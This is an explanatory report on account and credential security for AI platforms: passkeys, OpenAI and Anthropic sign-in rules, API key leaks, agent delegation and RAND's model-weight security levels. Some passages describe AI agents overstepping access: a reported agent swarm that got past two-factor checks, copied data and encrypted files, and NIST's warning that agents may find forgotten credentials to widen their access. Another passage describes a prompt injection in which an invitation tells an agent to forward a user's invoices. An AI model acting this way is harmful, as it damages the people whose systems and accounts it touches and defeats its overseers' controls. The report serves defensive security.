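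NIST also requires services to notify the user after every account recovery, which can't prevent a takeover but may shorten it. An intruder who controls the user's mailbox could delete the notice, so services must support at least two notification addresses. If the user has only one address on file and the recovery code went there, the service must also send a letter.

The attacker may not need account recovery if the ordinary sign-in page offers a weaker method. OpenAI, for example, still lets users who have added a passkey sign in with a password instead. A fake page could tell Anna that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for her password and a code, making the relay attack possible again. NIST's AAL2 rules require sites to offer a phishing-resistant method but not to remove the others. A passkey therefore fully protects against phishing only once the weaker methods are removed.

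Some sign-in pages reveal which accounts probably have no passkey. W3C describes a site that requests a passkey for some usernames and a password for others. An attacker can try a list of usernames and concentrate on the accounts for which the site requests a password.

### Faults in the second step

An application can also check the second factor incorrectly. If a site issues a full session token as soon as the password is correct, and only then shows the page that asks for the code, an intruder with the password could skip that page and go straight to the account. The site should first issue a token that works only for the second step, then replace it after the user completes that step. Passkeys also need careful programming. If a server accepts the wrong challenge, old signatures can be reused, and if it ignores the flag that shows whether a fingerprint or PIN was checked, it may count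 a touch as two factors.

In November 2026 David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN's *Erin Burnett OutFront* about a breach that involved a similar fault. *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* (Bureau of AI, 2026) summarizes his account. Kennedy said that more than 30 types of AI agents had probed an unnamed customer's systems, used valid credentials and exploited a flaw in how its application handled two-factor authentication. He said the agents then copied a substantial amount of data and encrypted the entire file system. According to Kennedy, this took 14 minutes, and the company noticed only after about four and a half hours, when its systems produced errors and restarted.

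Kennedy is the only original source for this account. Bureau of AI lists a single source, IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026), which reports the CNN interview, so the two write-ups don't corroborate each other. Nobody has independently verified the incident, and neither the company nor the flaw is public. Kennedy was responding to the breach, so was in a position to know the details, but anyone who sells security services has a commercial interest in alarming stories. Sperisen and colleagues' agents solved hacking exercises quickly enough to make the reported speed plausible, but that doesn't confirm that this attack happened as described.

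Even if every detail is correct, the account doesn't show that AI can break one-time codes or passkeys, because the agents already had valid credentials and the weakness was in the application. A passkey might have stopped them if the flaw affected only codes, but not if the application let them skip the second step.

Shorter sessions would not have helped much either, because 14 minutes is less than the strictest inactivity limit NIST recommends. Bureau of AI advises companies to test how each application enforces the second factor, not just whether it is switched on, and to be able to detect and respond to an attack within minutes.

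## Sign-in rules on AI platforms

A passkey protects an account only if the platform supports it and someone turns it on. OpenAI lets most users decide whether to turn one on, while Anthropic relies largely on the security of its users' email or Google accounts. OpenAI's strictest rules apply to people who want its models to refuse fewer requests for cybersecurity work. The table shows the rules as of autumn 2026, except those for Claude, which date from August.

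| Account | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Ordinary sign-in | MFA, passkeys, Advanced Account Security |
| ChatGPT or OpenAI API, business | Ordinary sign-in, unless the employer sets up single sign-on | MFA, which administrators can't enforce |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, individual | Identity check, Advanced Account Security, one physical security key | A backup physical key |
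| OpenAI's Daybreak Red, organization | Business verification, enforced single sign-on | |
| Claude, personal | Google sign-in or an emailed link | Stronger protection on the Google or email account |
| Claude, organization | The same, unless the employer sets up single sign-on | |

### Ordinary accounts

Turning on MFA for an OpenAI account covers both ChatGPT and the platform where developers manage API access. It doesn't sign out other devices, so an intruder who is already signed in stays signed in. To remove the intruder, the owner also has to select "Log out of all devices", which OpenAI warns can take up to 30 minutes.

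A user who has lost every second factor can ask OpenAI's support staff to restore access. After a verification process that can take a few days, support allows a single sign-in by email, and the user must then add a working method or switch MFA off. OpenAI offers this only once per account. This option can keep someone who loses a phone from also losing years of conversations, but an impostor could try to persuade support staff to let them in.

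Claude accounts have no password. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* describes two sign-in methods, a Google account or a link sent by email. It mentions no second factor or passkey provided by Anthropic. A user who protects their mailbox with a passkey therefore also protects their Claude account, but anyone who breaks into the mailbox can request a sign-in link at any time.

If the user opens the sign-in link on a different device from the one that requested it, Anthropic shows a code to type into the requesting device. Clicking an unexpected link therefore shouldn't be enough to let a stranger in. But an attacker with a fake sign-in page could request the link in the victim's name and then ask the victim for the code, the same relay attack that defeats one-time codes.

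### Single sign-on

Administrators can't currently require MFA across a ChatGPT workspace or an OpenAI API organization. A company that wants to require it has to use single sign-on and enforce MFA itself.

1. The employee enters a work email address on the AI platform.
2. The platform redirects the browser to the employer's sign-in service.
3. That service checks the employee with whatever factors the employer has chosen.
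4. It sends the platform a signed message confirming who has signed in, and the platform opens a session.

With single sign-on, the AI platform never receives the employee's password or passkey. According to Anthropic's *Log in to your Console account*, the developer console redirects members of an organization that has set up single sign-on. Once the employer proves that it owns its email domain, Anthropic can intercept sign-in attempts from addresses on that domain. On the Enterprise plan, an employer can also enforce single sign-on. Anthropic recommends testing the connection first; a faulty setup could lock out the whole company.

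The employer can set the rules and close the accounts of people who leave, all in one place, but the AI platform gives up control over sign-in. If the employer's sign-in service accepts a password and a text-message code, the platform in effect accepts them too, however dangerous its model is. An intruder who gets into an employee's central account may also reach every service connected to it.

### Advanced Account Security

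OpenAI launched Advanced Account Security on April 30, 2026, for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists, dissidents and elected officials. It closes the weaker routes that ordinary MFA leaves open. Enrolled users can no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by email or text message, or recover their account through email or a phone number. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that enrollment also signs the user out of all devices, which should eject anyone using a stolen session. Later sessions are shorter, and OpenAI emails the user about logins and stops using the account's conversations for training.

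At least one of the two required passkeys or security keys must work across devices, and the user must also save a set of recovery keys. Entering a recovery key starts a 48-hour wait before the account unlocks. The delay presumably gives the real owner a chance to notice a theft, but a security researcher who loses both sign-in methods on a Monday morning can't work in the account until Wednesday.

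Support staff can explain the options but can't reset the password, remove the setting or add a new sign-in method. Privacy Guides approves of this restriction in *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026), because attackers commonly take over accounts by deceiving support workers. But a user whose phone, security key and paper copy of the recovery keys all burn in a house fire may lose the account for good.

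Users can turn the setting off, which brings back passwords, text-message codes and email recovery and stops the login alerts. OpenAI says only that it "may" ask for a secure sign-in first. If it doesn't, an intruder with a stolen session could turn the setting off.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI made Advanced Account Security compulsory for some users within five weeks. The requirement applied to Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for giving vetted security workers more capable and permissive models. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive of these models had to enable the setting. Organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication.

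The June rule still allowed passkeys that sync through a cloud account. On July 9, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that individual members would need "hardware-backed passkeys" by September 1 or return to default access. The current help pages require a separate physical key, although the announcement's wording could also cover a key locked inside a laptop's security chip. A passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager doesn't count. On this point, OpenAI's rule is stricter than NIST's top assurance level, which a built-in chip can reach.

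OpenAI accepts only physical keys that have current FIDO2 certification and a private key that can't be copied off the device. It checks the device's model during registration. Two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120, are currently ineligible.

Users need only one physical key, and their second sign-in method may be a synced passkey. They choose which physical key to use for the cyber program in a separate step, but OpenAI's instructions don't make clear whether someone who signs in with the passkey can reach the permissive models without that key. If so, a thief who broke into the cloud account that syncs the passkey could bypass the hardware requirement.

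The deadline also changed. In August, OpenAI still listed it as September 1. Yubico (2026), which makes security keys and sells a discounted pair to OpenAI's users, announced on September 1 that the requirement had taken effect. OpenAI's current help pages give existing individual members until October 1.

OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general-purpose models, and adults with an eligible paid plan can apply for it as individuals. Daybreak Red adds specialized cyber models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and is open only to approved organizations, with some exceptions. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until someone enables them. This default probably protects better against accidental use than against intruders, since an intruder in a user's account could also enable them.

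A member who disables Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose approval. To regain it, the member must fix the settings, verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. This partly offsets the risk of letting members disable the protection, because an intruder who weakens the account may lose the access they wanted.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires organizations to complete business verification, and companies using Daybreak Red must enforce single sign-on. Software that calls GPT-6 Cyber, the program's most restricted model, must by default connect from approved network addresses. The guide doesn't specify which authentication factors the employer's sign-in service must use. How well single sign-on resists phishing therefore depends on the employer, so the attestation that OpenAI described in April is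 still important.

### What identity verification adds

A second factor doesn't show who opened an account. A criminal can register under a false name and still use a hardware key to protect the account against phishing. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the identity check and the passkey as separate stages, with the first connecting a real person to the account and the second protecting that account at later sign-ins.

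In April 2025, OpenAI announced identity verification for organizations using its API, saying that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Dataconomy's *No ID, no AI* (2025) suggested that OpenAI also wanted to protect its intellectual property after an investigation into possible data theft by a group linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires a person to show an original government ID to a camera and may also require a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs. Each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder for one criminal to collect dozens of verified accounts. Businesses may have to supply registration and tax details.

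Anthropic also checks identities, but only "for a few use cases". It had not specified which ones when Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reported the change. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reported that the company had not disclosed what share of users would be checked. People who fail, often because of a blurry photo, get several attempts, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

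Verification can't stop a real person from selling a verified account. Yubico argues that hardware keys disrupt this trade, and a password is useless to the buyer without the key. But the seller could mail the key to the buyer or register the buyer's own key to the account. Requiring keys probably does more to prevent bulk resale than individual sales. Verifying a company also doesn't vet everyone who works for it. Outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview partly through a contractor's access.

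The checks also create a new collection of sensitive data, including selfies, and users can't change their faces after a theft as they could a password. Both companies use the same provider, Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification* states that Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic can view the records, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images or train models on identity data. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems but concentrates them at a supplier, a risk that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about, according to ID Tech Wire.

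### Optional or compulsory protection

The best-known argument for making hardware keys compulsory comes from Google, which gave them to all 85,000 of its employees in 2017 and afterwards reported no successful phishing attacks on employee accounts, according to The Next Web. The result fits how the keys work, although it is Google's own account. Those employees also had an employer to pay for the keys and replace lost ones, unlike a person with a free ChatGPT account.

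Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes the drawbacks of requiring hardware keys. Somebody has to buy, ship and replace them. Some phones can't use a key that has only a USB-C plug, and people with limited dexterity or vision may struggle to use one. In countries where the keys aren't on sale, the rule may shut people out of the strongest models. Yubico's discounted pair became available in ten more countries in September, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico, and members can use other compatible keys, but neither helps people who can't afford any key.

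Forrester suggests combining software passkeys that stay on one device with secure syncing and continuous checks on the user's behavior. The first two conflict, because a passkey that syncs no longer stays on one device. A synced passkey would be cheaper than a physical key and easier to recover if lost, but an attacker could again get in by breaking into the cloud account, a risk that OpenAI's July rule removed.

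These rules can lock users out in practice. Individual Daybreak users need Advanced Account Security even if they belong to a business workspace, but it isn't available for accounts on a domain that an employer has claimed. One user described this conflict in the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. The user had had access since April through a work address that couldn't enroll. On support's advice, the user opened a personal account and completed the identity check there, but failed verification. The limit of one verified account per person may be the reason, though OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions.

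OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue users' access after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. In August, it allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. Users can now try again if the system offers another attempt, but support staff still can't override a result, so a wrongly rejected defender may have no way to get the decision corrected.

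These drawbacks are easier to justify for the cyber program than for ordinary chat accounts. The theft of a chat account mostly harms its owner, who can reasonably decide that a permanent lockout would be worse. Someone who steals a vetted cyber account can use it against strangers who had no say in how its owner protected it.

Requiring the strictest setting for everyone would also lock many people out of their accounts. If one user in a thousand lost every sign-in method and recovery key each year, a service with 100 million users would lock out 100,000 people. OpenAI's announcement and help pages don't give the number of people who have enrolled or lost their accounts, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

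A milder default would avoid most of that harm. A platform could prompt every user to create a synced passkey and keep a slow, careful recovery process for those who lose it. Recovery would remain a weak point, but fewer people would depend on passwords and codes every day. The case for letting business administrators require MFA is even stronger, because employees who get locked out can turn to an administrator. A small firm that uses OpenAI's services without single sign-on can only ask its staff to turn on MFA.

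## API keys, service accounts and AI agents

A developer who signs in with a hardware key can then create an API key that works without it. Anyone who has the API key can use it, and a program usually sends it with nobody present to supply a second factor. Giving the program a second secret would add little security, because both secrets would be on the same server and a thief who found one would probably find the other.

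### From creation to revocation

On Anthropic's platform, a developer creating an API key names it, links it to an owner and chooses when it expires. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists preset lifetimes from three hours to 30 days, a custom period and "Never", which is unavailable if the organization has set a maximum lifetime. Nobody can change the expiry date later. A personal key acts as its user and stops working when that person loses access to the organization. A service account key depends on its service account in the same way. Older workspace keys have no owner, so a former employee who kept a copy could still use it.

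The developer then has to put the key where the program can find it, often in an environment variable, a named setting that running software can read. Any other code in the same program can read it too. Most programs include packages written by outsiders, so an attacker who adds a few lines of malicious code to a popular package can collect keys from the companies that install it.

Many keys leak without an attacker. A developer can paste one into a source file for a quick test, then upload the file to GitHub. Deleting the line later leaves the key in the file's history. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, people also often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Krebs on Security, a news site, reported in May 2026 that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had exposed credentials to several highly privileged government cloud accounts in a public GitHub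 archive. In July 2025, the site reported that an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency had leaked an API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

A thief can use a leaked key immediately, and someone has to notice the leak before the key is revoked. OpenAI immediately disables any of its keys that it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. It can't see a company's private logs, so if a key leaks through those, the first sign may be an unexpected bill. Anthropic's customers can disable a key, which is reversible, or delete it permanently. Disabling it first is useful when nobody is sure which programs depend on it.

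### How many AI keys leak

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaks, searches public code on GitHub. The number of leaked secrets of all kinds rose by 34% to about 28.65 million, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, so AI services accounted for between 4% and 5% of the total.

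The number of public commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, also grew by 43%. Leaked secrets per commit therefore fell by about 6% overall, but leaked AI secrets per commit rose by about 27%. One reason for the rise may be that GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing secrets it recognizes, misses keys from newer vendors much more often. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone.

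Commits written with an AI assistant were twice as likely to leak a secret. The assistants may not have caused the leaks, because their users may be less experienced or build more software that needs keys. The totals also don't measure how many keys criminals used, and they exclude keys that leaked through private logs or malicious packages.

### Theft and resale of model access

Sysdig, a cloud security company, calls the use of stolen credentials to run AI models "LLMjacking". In the first case it described, in May 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in an outdated copy of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They took cloud credentials from the server and used them to try to reach Anthropic's Claude models in the victim's cloud account. They planned to sell access to other criminals while the victim paid for the usage.

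Sysdig estimated that an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) describes this as a worst case, in which the attacker uses Claude 2.x up to the account's limit in several regions. Using up the limit also blocks the victim's own software from the model.

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that attackers were also trying to enable models that the account's owner had never turned on, so even a company that doesn't use AI could be charged for the attackers' usage. Sysdig raised its estimate of the victim's costs to over $100,000 a day for newer models. These estimates reflect 2024 models and prices. MSSP Alert also reported an actual case in which a victim owed $30,000 after three hours.

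Some of the buyers had been banned by AI companies or were in sanctioned countries. A stolen key lets them avoid the identity checks as well as the cost.

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network the company calls Storm-2139 collected customer credentials that were already exposed in public sources, used them to enter accounts with AI services, and resold the access. Microsoft says they also developed tools to bypass the safeguards of services including its own Azure OpenAI Service. In its proposed amended complaint against the network, Microsoft alleges that the scheme produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

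Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The case was secret until mid-January 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and left others unidentified. There appears to be no public final judgment, so the account of the scheme remains Microsoft's allegation. The suit's power to deter other groups is probably limited because it is civil and its named defendants are in four jurisdictions.

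### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Narrow permissions reduce the damage from a stolen key, but developers have to choose them. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* describes "Restricted" and "Read Only" settings, but full permissions are the default, and the form for creating a service account key doesn't show these choices. If a program needs to call a model, its key must allow that, so anyone who steals the key can call the model too.

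A spending limit caps the financial loss from a stolen key. OpenAI warns that alerts alone don't stop requests, so the customer has to turn on hard enforcement. But a thief who reaches the limit also shuts down the customer's own service. For a hobby project, an outage is clearly better than a large bill, but a hospital might prefer to pay the bill to keep its service running.

With network restrictions, the platform rejects requests from outside a list of approved IP addresses. OpenAI lets customers set such a list for a whole organization or a single project. The list makes a key copied from GitHub useless on the thief's own computer. It doesn't stop a malicious package on the customer's server from using the key, because requests from there come from an approved address. The list also has no effect on people signing in to OpenAI's website.

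Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule. It limits how long a stolen key works, much as shorter sessions do for a stolen session token. Even monthly replacement usually leaves a thief enough time to run up a large bill, and each replacement can break a program that somebody forgot to update.

### Workload identity

Workload identity removes the stored key. A program running on a cloud platform doesn't need a secret of its own to prove what it is, because the platform started it and can vouch for it. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange:

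1. The cloud platform gives the program an identity token, a signed statement of which program it is.
2. The program sends this token to Anthropic and names a rule that the customer's administrator has set up.
3. Anthropic checks the signature with the platform's public key and compares the statement with the rule, which might accept only the program called "worker" in the production system.
4. If they match, Anthropic issues an access token for a particular service account.
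5. The program uses the access token for its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The customer can set the access token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, and the default is one hour. The access token also can't last more than twice the identity token's remaining lifetime, except that the limit never falls below one minute. For example, if the identity token has ten minutes left, the access token can last at most 20 minutes.

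Anthropic made workload identity federation generally available on June 17, 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar system for its API and Codex. Phone apps have no cloud platform to verify their identity, but they can use a related method on Anthropic's platform. Apple's App Attest service confirms that the app is genuine, and Anthropic then issues a one-hour token.

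Careless setup can undo much of the benefit. A rule that accepts every program in the production system gives them all the same access. A permanent cloud password that can obtain identity tokens is still a long-lived secret that someone could steal. Anthropic's software also uses an ordinary API key instead if it finds one, so a company that forgets to delete the old key may keep using it without noticing.

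### A year compared with an hour

The victim described by MSSP Alert lost $10,000 an hour. Suppose a thief copies a credential at a random point in its lifetime and spends at that rate until it expires. A key valid for a year has an average of 4,380 hours left, so the average loss is $43.8 million. A one-hour token has an average of half an hour left, so the average loss is $5,000.

| Situation | Key valid for a year | Token valid for an hour |
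|---|---|---|
| Average time left when copied | 182.5 days | 30 minutes |
| Thief finds it in a log two days old | Probably still works | Has expired |
| Average loss if the owner cuts off access after 24 hours | About $240,000 | $5,000 |
| Intruder stays on the server | Can use the key until someone revokes it | Can keep obtaining new tokens |

The key remains usable 8,760 times as long, but the loss is only 48 times as large if the owner notices the theft within a day. If the owner noticed within ten minutes, the losses would be nearly equal. Short lifetimes therefore matter most when an organization is slow to detect theft or when a leak goes unnoticed in old files.

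At this rate, a $2,000 spending limit would run out in 12 minutes, before most of the stolen tokens expired. A company worried mainly about its bill might gain more from the limit, which is also easier to set up. The limit wouldn't do much for a company worried about dangerous use of a restricted model, because $2,000 still pays for a lot of use.

A thief can use a stolen access token as easily as a stolen key while the token is valid. NIST recommends a further defense, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the program must also prove that it holds a private key. The device-bound browser sessions that Google has introduced in Chrome use the same principle.

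### Agents that act for a user

An AI agent needs some of its user's access to be useful. The quickest way to provide it is to hand over the user's password, and NIST reports that this has become common. The service then can't distinguish the agent from the user, so it logs everything the agent does as the user's activity.

OAuth, an established standard for granting limited access, avoids this. Suppose Anna wants an agent to find a free afternoon in her calendar:

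1. The agent sends her browser to the calendar service with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Anna signs in on the service's own page, with her passkey if she has one, and reviews the list.
3. If she approves, the service gives the agent an access token that covers only those permissions.
4. The agent uses the token to read the calendar, and Anna can cancel it without changing her password.

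The benefit of narrow permissions is clearest in a prompt injection attack, where someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a meeting invitation that tells it to forward Anna's invoices. A read-only calendar token wouldn't let the agent forward anything, but full access to her mailbox would, and it would also let the agent read the sign-in links that Anthropic emails to Claude users and the recovery codes that other services send.

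OAuth doesn't help if Anna approves more access than the task needs. Her passkey doesn't help either, because she is on the real site and the request is genuine. Excessive permissions are more dangerous with agents than with ordinary software because agents choose their own steps. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may delete entire datasets by mistake, or find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 also involved credentials.

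Many developers run coding agents on their laptops under their own user accounts, which gives the agents access to nearly everything the developer can reach. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox. Asking the user to approve each new step is a weaker safeguard, because too many requests cause the same fatigue as repeated sign-in prompts. An agent that is allowed to ask its user questions could also ask for a password.

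An administrator can instead give the agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for. A log can then show that Anna's agent deleted a file on her behalf, and the administrator can block the agent without blocking Anna. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation. This should catch an agent that someone has altered, but not an unaltered agent following instructions hidden in an invitation, so the agent's permissions still have to be narrow.

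Some controls on agent access already work inside companies. Anthropic describes an arrangement in which its agent uses a short-lived signed token for each call to a customer's systems, and Anthropic stores no long-lived credential for those systems. Delegation between agents is less settled. If Anna's calendar agent asks another agent to book a train, that agent should receive her dates but not her whole calendar. NIST points to the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to narrow permissions at each such step. South (2025), lead editor of a white paper on agent identity, lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise.

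### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has so far published proposals and advice on agent identity, but no standard. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) asked for comments on a possible project. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing how far existing standards such as OAuth can identify agents, limit their permissions and link their actions to a person. The planned result is a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

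The first phase covers agents inside organizations, where administrators control both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the harder problem for a website that can't tell whether a visitor is a customer or the customer's software. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2, is looking at ways to give agents authenticators tied to a user's identity, but NIST says that work is in its early phases.

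The February paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed it with a blog post in August on bad habits that agent developers were repeating, and another in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As of mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* summarized the comments and invited more, and a draft project description was still to come. It uses "SI", for superintelligence, where the February paper used "AI".

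On September 15, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens, including those that programs use to call an API. A company deploying agents can apply that advice without waiting for the practice guide.

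## Access to model weights inside a developer

Developers apply their strictest access rules to the machines that hold model weights, because copied weights cannot be cancelled like a stolen API key and do not expire like a short-lived token. The rules still have to let people work, since training, testing and serving a model all require machines that read its weights.

### Where the copies are

During training, thousands of chips hold a large model's weights in memory and keep updating them. The training software regularly saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, to storage so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Researchers load checkpoints to test the model, to fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower purpose) or to study its inner workings (interpretability research). Once the model is in service, every data center that answers requests needs a copy, and so does any customer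 that runs the model on its own premises.

A thief needs only one of these copies, so strong protection for the main storage system achieves little if a researcher has left a second copy on a test server with an old password. If a company had ten copies and each had a 1% chance of theft in a year, its chance of losing at least one would be nearly 10%.

Each person with access adds risk too, because an outsider can bribe, threaten or impersonate them. A state can also train agents to be strong job applicants. RAND (2024) points out that many companies hire on similar criteria, so a state can start this training long before it picks a target. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

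### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use RAND's vocabulary of 38 attack techniques, five classes of attacker and five security levels. RAND's experts scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each technique against an average technology company. RAND then generally put the safeguards against a technique in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that technique. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

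| Level | Attackers it should stop | Sign-in and permission | Where the weights may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Password plus a text-message or app code; access only for relevant groups of staff | Mostly with ordinary cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Hardware security key, for every action or again after about 60 seconds | Servers only, never laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No permanent access; two people approve changes to sensitive code | A few central locations, where nobody can simply read the file |
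| SL4 | Leading state groups | Code changes wait about 24 hours for review; even two people together can't reach the machines without further approval | Physically separate setups with output limits built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | Nobody works with the system alone; no recovery for lost keys | A completely isolated network or tamperproof hardware |

Codes that a fake sign-in page can relay are acceptable only at SL1. The 60-second rule at SL2 is far stricter than the 15-minute inactivity limit that NIST recommends at its highest assurance level.

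SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 therefore limits how many people have each type of access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. SL3 also requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. At SL4, the team grows to about 100 and can veto product decisions.

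RAND describes these lists as benchmarks rather than a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions about the top of the scale ranged from the view that SL3 would keep out every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

### Using weights without reading them

At SL3, even an authorized researcher can't open the weights file, because anyone who can read it can copy it. RAND suggests three ways researchers can still work with the weights.

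The security team can approve a small set of functions that are hard to abuse. For ordinary use, a user sends text and receives only the answer. For fine-tuning, a researcher can send in data, receive the results of the model's last layer and send back corrections without seeing the weights. Each function needs careful review. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a program could call it billions of times and rebuild the model.

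A researcher who needs more freedom can run any code on a machine that limits how much data comes out, or work in a room where the computers have no outside connection and nobody may carry storage devices in or out. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability, fit none of these arrangements because they give full access to the weights. Interpretability is one way to look for dangerous behavior in a model, so rules meant to prevent theft of the weights can slow safety research.

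### Approval by two people

At SL3, at least two people have to approve every update to security-sensitive code. RAND warns that this rule is useless if the software has a "force submit" option or someone can edit the files directly. Making an authorized copy of the full weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

Two-person approval also fails against an intruder who controls two employees' laptops, because the intruder can use one to propose a malicious change in the middle of the night and the other to approve it. The 24-hour wait at SL4 gives other staff time to notice and block the change. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for the top level, suggests enforcing joint approval with cryptography. Each person holds part of a secret, and neither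 part works alone. At least one of the two people must come from the small group with the highest internal clearance.

Anthropic (2026) lists similar controls in plans it first published in October 2024. An employee who wants access to weights gives a reason, confirms the request on a hardware device and waits for approval. The access is temporary. The plans also include fake weights files, which nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any access to them signals an intruder. RAND includes such decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

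### Encryption keys and confidential computing

Encryption makes a stolen disk useless as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. RAND recommends keeping the keys in a dedicated key management system from SL2 on, and removing every way of recovering a lost key at SL5. The company could then lose the data for good, but an impostor would have no recovery process to exploit.

Ordinary chips can't compute with encrypted weights, so a running model needs a decrypted copy in memory. An intruder who controls the host computer could read it there. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware that the rest of the computer can't look into:

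1. The sealed area creates the encryption key and never releases it.
2. The chip proves cryptographically what it is and which software it started with.
3. It runs only code that reviewers have audited and signed.
4. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as the next major step, although in 2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still see gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of the isolation, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also combine approved operations that are harmless individually into a sequence that leaks data. The chip could accept only approved sequences, but it is unclear how well this would work for training and research.

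RAND's more ambitious idea for SL5 is a tamperproof device that holds the weights themselves and can only run and fine-tune the model. RAND knew of no working example. The agenda *AI Security Priorities* proposes weight-protecting hardware modules for places where trusted execution environments are not secure enough, such as sensitive national security sites. It adds that these modules could help countries verify each other's commitments about how they deploy and access models.

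### How long a model takes to leave

Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the fact that a model is very large and its answers are small. In one of RAND's SL3 examples, a server that holds the weights can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. For a model of one terabyte, or a trillion bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 / 400,000 = 2,500,000 hours, or about 285 years

The table compares this rate with RAND's other caps and with an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits per second.

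| Limit | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the model's size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3 example) | 285 years | 29 years |

The last column assumes that the SL4 limit is still 5% of the full terabyte. This column matters because a thief may not need an exact copy. Models often work well with four bits per weight, which would shrink a terabyte of 16-bit weights to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of specialized parts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for a dangerous capability. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file.

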